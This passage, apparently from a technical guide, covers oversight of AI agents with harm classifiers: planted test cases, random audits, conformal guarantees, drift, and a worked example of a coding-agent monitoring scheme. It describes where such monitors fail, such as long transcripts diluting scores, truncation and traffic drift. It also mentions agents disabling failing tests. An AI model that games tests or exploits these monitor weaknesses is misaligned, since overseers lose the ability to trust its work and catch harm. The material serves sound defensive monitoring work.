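Planted cases also share the weaknesses of padded and generated test transcripts, in which the harm may stand out or follow one author's style. Developers may add old cases to the training data, and good results on those cases then mainly reflect memorization. If the operator sends hundreds of planted cases to reviewers who normally receive a few real ones, they will come to expect tests. It is better to stop most planted cases after the classifier has labeled them and let only a few continue, to test the rest of the process.

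### Random human audits

A random sample of live sessions avoids the bias of planted cases because it reflects the harm that actually occurs, but it has to be very large. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers who read 30,000 random transcripts would find about three on average, with a 5% chance of finding none. At ten minutes per transcript, this would take 5,000 hours. Even then, if the classifier had flagged two of the three, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 9% to 99%.

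Reviewers find more harmful sessions per hour when they read the more suspicious ones at a higher rate, but their estimate of how many the classifier missed can still be unreliable. Suppose they read one in ten of the unflagged sessions with fairly high scores, and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each harmful session they find counts as ten in the estimate if it came from the first group, and as 1,000 if it came from the second. Dilution lowers the scores of long harmful transcripts, so many of the misses will be in the second group, where finding just one can change the estimate substantially.

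Sandoval and Topcu needed only 300 labels per audit because much of their simulated traffic was harmful. One audit sample contained 47 unsafe items. If only one item in 10,000 were unsafe, a random sample of 300 would most likely contain none. Their system also audits only after an alarm, so when new harm raised no alarm, the system collected no labels that could have revealed the failure. Some audits should therefore take place on a fixed schedule.

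Random audits work much better for common problems. If agents disable a failing test in 1% of sessions, a review of 1,000 random sessions will find about ten examples. The operator can also use audits to measure how often the classifier flags harmless sessions, and to find unfamiliar behaviour to turn into new planted cases.

### Abstention and statistical guarantees

A classifier can decline to decide and pass the transcript to a person or a stronger model. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005, gives a rule for when to do so:

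1. For each of n labelled transcripts, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Choose an error limit ε and sort these values from low to high. Let q be the value at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
3. For a new transcript, keep every label for which 1 minus its probability is at most q.
4. Abstain if both labels remain, or neither.

The remaining labels include the correct one with a probability of at least 1 − ε, as long as the new transcript is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that nothing about its origin sets it apart from them. The guarantee is an average over all transcripts, which makes it nearly worthless when harm is rare. At our base rate, a classifier that always kept only the label "harmless" would be right 99.99% of the time but would miss every harmful session.

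Conformal risk control limits a chosen kind of error instead. Gao describes it as calibrating a setting to bound an expected loss, provided the loss moves in only one direction as the setting changes. Missed harm meets this condition, because lowering the threshold can only reduce it. With n harmful test cases and a limit α on the miss rate, the operator picks the highest threshold for which

(missed cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

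With 100 cases and a 10% limit, the classifier may miss at most nine, since 10/101 is just under 10%. If it misses 40, the operator has to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

Drift violates the assumption behind both methods. If sessions become longer and harmful ones start to score lower, the classifier may miss 40% of them while the calculated limit stays at 10%, because the calculation uses only the old cases. If those cases were planted, the limit never applied to other kinds of harm. Gao adds that guarantees of this type don't extend to a series of redeployments, so an operator who recalibrates monthly can't assume that the limit will hold every month.

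In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a fix that gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic, using the ratio p_new(x) / p_old(x). Leong tried an approximate version after moving from harmless prompts to rephrased harmful ones. For Llama Guard 3, the share of prompts whose correct label was kept fell from 89% to about 18%, and reweighting raised it only to 19%. The embeddings had so many dimensions that a simple model could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. Every old prompt therefore received the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting.

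Cutting the embeddings to 32 dimensions improved the share from 56% to 89% on another set of harmful prompts. But all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones harmful, so the test combined drift with a complete change of labels. The large drop mainly shows that a classifier's results on harmless text are weak evidence of how it will perform on harmful text.

### A monitoring scheme for a coding agent

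Consider a hypothetical coding service with 600,000 sessions a month, of which about 60 are harmful. The operator divides them into four ranges of length and checks each range separately:

- Every day, the share of transcripts without a readable verdict.
- Every week, the share of tool output, the distribution of scores, the alarm rate, and the rate of disagreement between whole-transcript and piecewise verdicts on a 1% sample.
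- Every month, and after any update to the classifier, the agent or the software around them, the same 100 planted cases placed in recent harmless sessions of each length.
- Every month, 1,000 human reviews. Of these, 400 cover sessions on which the whole-transcript and piecewise verdicts disagree, and 600 cover random sessions, with 150 from each range.

Checking four statistics in each of four ranges makes 16 tests a week. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate, the operator would investigate nearly one false alarm a week on average. Setting each test's false alarm rate at 0.3% keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% a week.

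The table shows an invented pair of months.

| Tokens in transcript | Sessions per month | Flagged last month | Flagged this month | Unreadable this month | Planted cases caught, last month to this month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 | 300,000 | 300 | 310 | 0% | 84 to 85 |
| 32,000 to 128,000 | 180,000 | 216 | 205 | 0% | 76 to 74 |
| 128,000 to 400,000 | 90,000 | 135 | 128 | 0.1% | 63 to 60 |
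| Over 400,000 | 30,000 | 60 | 15 | 4% | 52 to 29 |

The classifier flagged 658 sessions in total, down from 711, a drop small enough to be chance. But in the longest sessions, alarms fell by three quarters, far more than chance would explain. The planted cases confirm that recall has fallen in those sessions.

The daily check would have raised the first alarm, because 4% of the longest sessions, or about 1,200, have no readable verdict. But missing verdicts can explain only a small part of the problem. If they affected planted cases at the same rate, the number caught would have fallen from 52 to about 50, but it fell to 29.

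The operator next puts the planted cases back into last month's sessions and runs the current classifier on them. The classifier catches only 30, so the traffic is probably not the cause. The operator then checks recent updates and finds that the software now cuts off every transcript at 400,000 tokens. This removed the harmful step in some sessions and the closing instruction to give a verdict in others. Until it fixes the fault, the operator runs the classifier on pieces of these transcripts and sends any alarms to a stronger model. Afterwards, it repeats the planted tests and reclassifies all 30,000 long sessions from that month.
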